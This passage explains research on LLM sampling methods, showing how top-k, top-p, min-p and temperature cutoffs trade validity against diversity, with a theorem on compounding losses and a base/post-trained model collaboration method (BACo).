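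The researchers describe the effect of a cutoff with two measures. Precision is the share of the remaining tokens that are valid, and recall is the share of valid continuations that are still possible. Cutting the list after "bike" gives 100% precision and 80% recall, again assuming that each valid token leads to equally many products. Reaching 100% recall requires keeping "the" as well, which lowers precision to 83%.

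To test whether a token was valid in a real story, the researchers forced the model to use it, then let the model finish the text by always taking the most probable next token. A language model scored the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality, and the researchers counted the token as valid if the scores reached 9.

In one test, Qwen3.5-35B began a story with "In". The next token ranked 208th led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7. The one ranked 507th led to "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt", which scored 10. The one ranked 10,002nd led to a story set in "Eco-Station 42", which also scored 10. Any single cutoff that admits the two higher-scoring openings also admits "Ineeded".

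The researchers repeated this over three consecutive steps, trying 100 candidates at each, and found that the trade-off between precision and recall got worse with each step. They also compared model sizes, using nine of the study's 14 models, from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Larger models had slightly better order on average, but at a required precision of 80%, recall was low at every size and did not rise steadily as size increased. Each of these averages comes from only three prompts and positions.

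The judging model agreed with people on 80.9% of 100 texts. Errors in its labels would mix valid and invalid tokens together even if the tested model had ranked them perfectly, so the true order is probably somewhat better than it looks. Different valid tokens can still lead to similar ideas. The story in Eco-Station 42 is about a woman named Elara, a name the model uses often, and so is another story that began from a very rare opening, the token ranked 42,273rd.

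### How small losses multiply

A slightly imperfect cutoff does little harm at a single step, but the losses compound over a whole answer. If the cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, it keeps 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the valid answers.

Loosening the cutoff does not solve this, because precision also multiplies across steps. Suppose that 90% of finished answers must be valid, and that a precision of 98% or more at any step removes a fifth of the valid continuations. At most five steps can fall below 98%, since 0.98⁶ is less than 90%. In an answer with ten steps, at least five must therefore reach 98%, which leaves at most 33% of the valid answers. With 30 steps, at least 25 must reach 98%, which leaves at most 0.4%.

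Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove the general version. If there are m steps at which high precision always costs a fixed share of the valid continuations, and the required validity is 1 − δ, then

recall ≤ (1 − δ)^(−C) × e^(−cm),

where c and C are positive constants that depend on how severe the trade-off is at each step. Recall falls exponentially as the number of such steps grows, however cleverly the cutoff adapts to each one.

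The proof assumes that the software draws evenly from the tokens that remain, but real samplers draw in proportion to probability. In the min-p example, one of the five remaining tokens is invalid, so precision is 80%, yet the software would draw that token only 3% of the time. Real samplers can therefore use a looser cutoff than the theorem suggests. However, their output is less varied, because they hardly ever draw valid but improbable tokens such as "kettle", even when those tokens pass the cutoff.

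The theorem also covers only methods that rank the tokens and cut the list at some point. It does not rule out methods that use other information to pick valid tokens from further down the list. It does not apply to prompts or further training, which change the ranking, or to generating many complete answers and discarding the bad ones.

To see what better selection could achieve, the researchers let a sampler use the validity labels for the first two tokens of each text. Its texts had an average embedding distance of 0.40. At their best settings with a validity of at least 80%, top-k reached 0.33, min-p 0.29 and top-p 0.25, and sampling with no cutoff also gave 0.25. The results varied a lot between tests, so the order of the three cutoffs means little. The sampler with labels drew evenly from the valid tokens, so some of its lead may come from a flatter probability distribution rather than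 a better ranking of tokens.

### When the order is right but the shape is wrong

A second theorem, about temperature alone, assumes that every valid token ranks above every invalid one and that probabilities shrink by a constant factor q from each rank to the next. With v valid tokens, the chance of drawing a valid one is 1 − q^v.

If a step has two valid tokens and must produce a valid one 99% of the time, then q² = 0.01, so q = 0.1, and the two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 9%. Their effective number is 1.36 out of 2, a diversity of 68%. Over ten such steps, diversity falls to 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. Raising the temperature would make the two tokens' probabilities more equal, but it would also make invalid tokens more likely.

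Real distributions are less regular, so the researchers checked the idea on tasks where every valid answer can be listed. They asked models for sequences of random digits and calculated the exact probability of every possible sequence. With Olmo 3 7B, the trade-off got worse as sequences grew from two digits to four, as the theorem predicts.

They also told a sampler how many tokens were valid at each step and had it keep that many from the top of the list. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, this sampler reached the maximum for both validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, so after the cut a high temperature could even out the probabilities without letting invalid tokens in. Ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p did worse because none of them cut the list in the right place. When the model had to produce digits whose sum met a condition,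 even the sampler with the extra information did not reach the maximum, so the model must also have ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones.

### Drawing from two models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, tried to combine the variety of a base model with the quality of its post-trained version. On requests from real users, post-training reduced Llama 3 8B's distinct answers from 8.13 to 2.58 out of ten and raised average quality, as scored by a reward model, from 1.28 to 7.62.

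The BACo method runs a base model and a post-trained model on the same text and chooses which one supplies the next token. One rule uses the base model when its highest token probability is below a threshold γ, a sign that several continuations are plausible. Another uses the post-trained model for function words, such as "and" or "if". BACo switches models only between words, so that it does not join fragments from both models in one word.

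Suppose γ is 0.5. After "Collapsible", the base model's most likely next word has a probability of 0.35, so the base model picks the product, which might well be "kettle". Later in the description, its most likely next word has a probability of 0.8, so the post-trained model picks the word instead. This adds variety mainly where several next words are plausible, whereas a higher temperature adds randomness everywhere. Raising γ makes the base model pick more of the words.

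Wang and colleagues tested the method on instructions, dialogue and creative writing with two pairs of small models. The best combination of rules improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the strongest competing method that needs no retraining, and human ratings supported the result. The percentage summarises the balance between many pairs of measures, so it does not mean that the models produced a fifth more ideas.

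The theorem about cutoffs does not apply here, because the method uses two rankings. The method can still fail, since a base model sometimes ranks nonsense highly too. It also requires access to both versions of a model and has to run them side by side.

### Which settings users can change

Users of models with downloadable weights can change all of these settings. Common software for running such models, including Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, offers min-p. Nguyen and colleagues recommend setting b between 0.05 and 0.1.

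Users of commercial models have less control over sampling. Researchers could set the temperature of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Deng and colleagues report that the newer gpt-5.6-sol has no temperature setting. To get more varied ideas from that model, users have to change the prompt, which has produced larger gains than changing the temperature.
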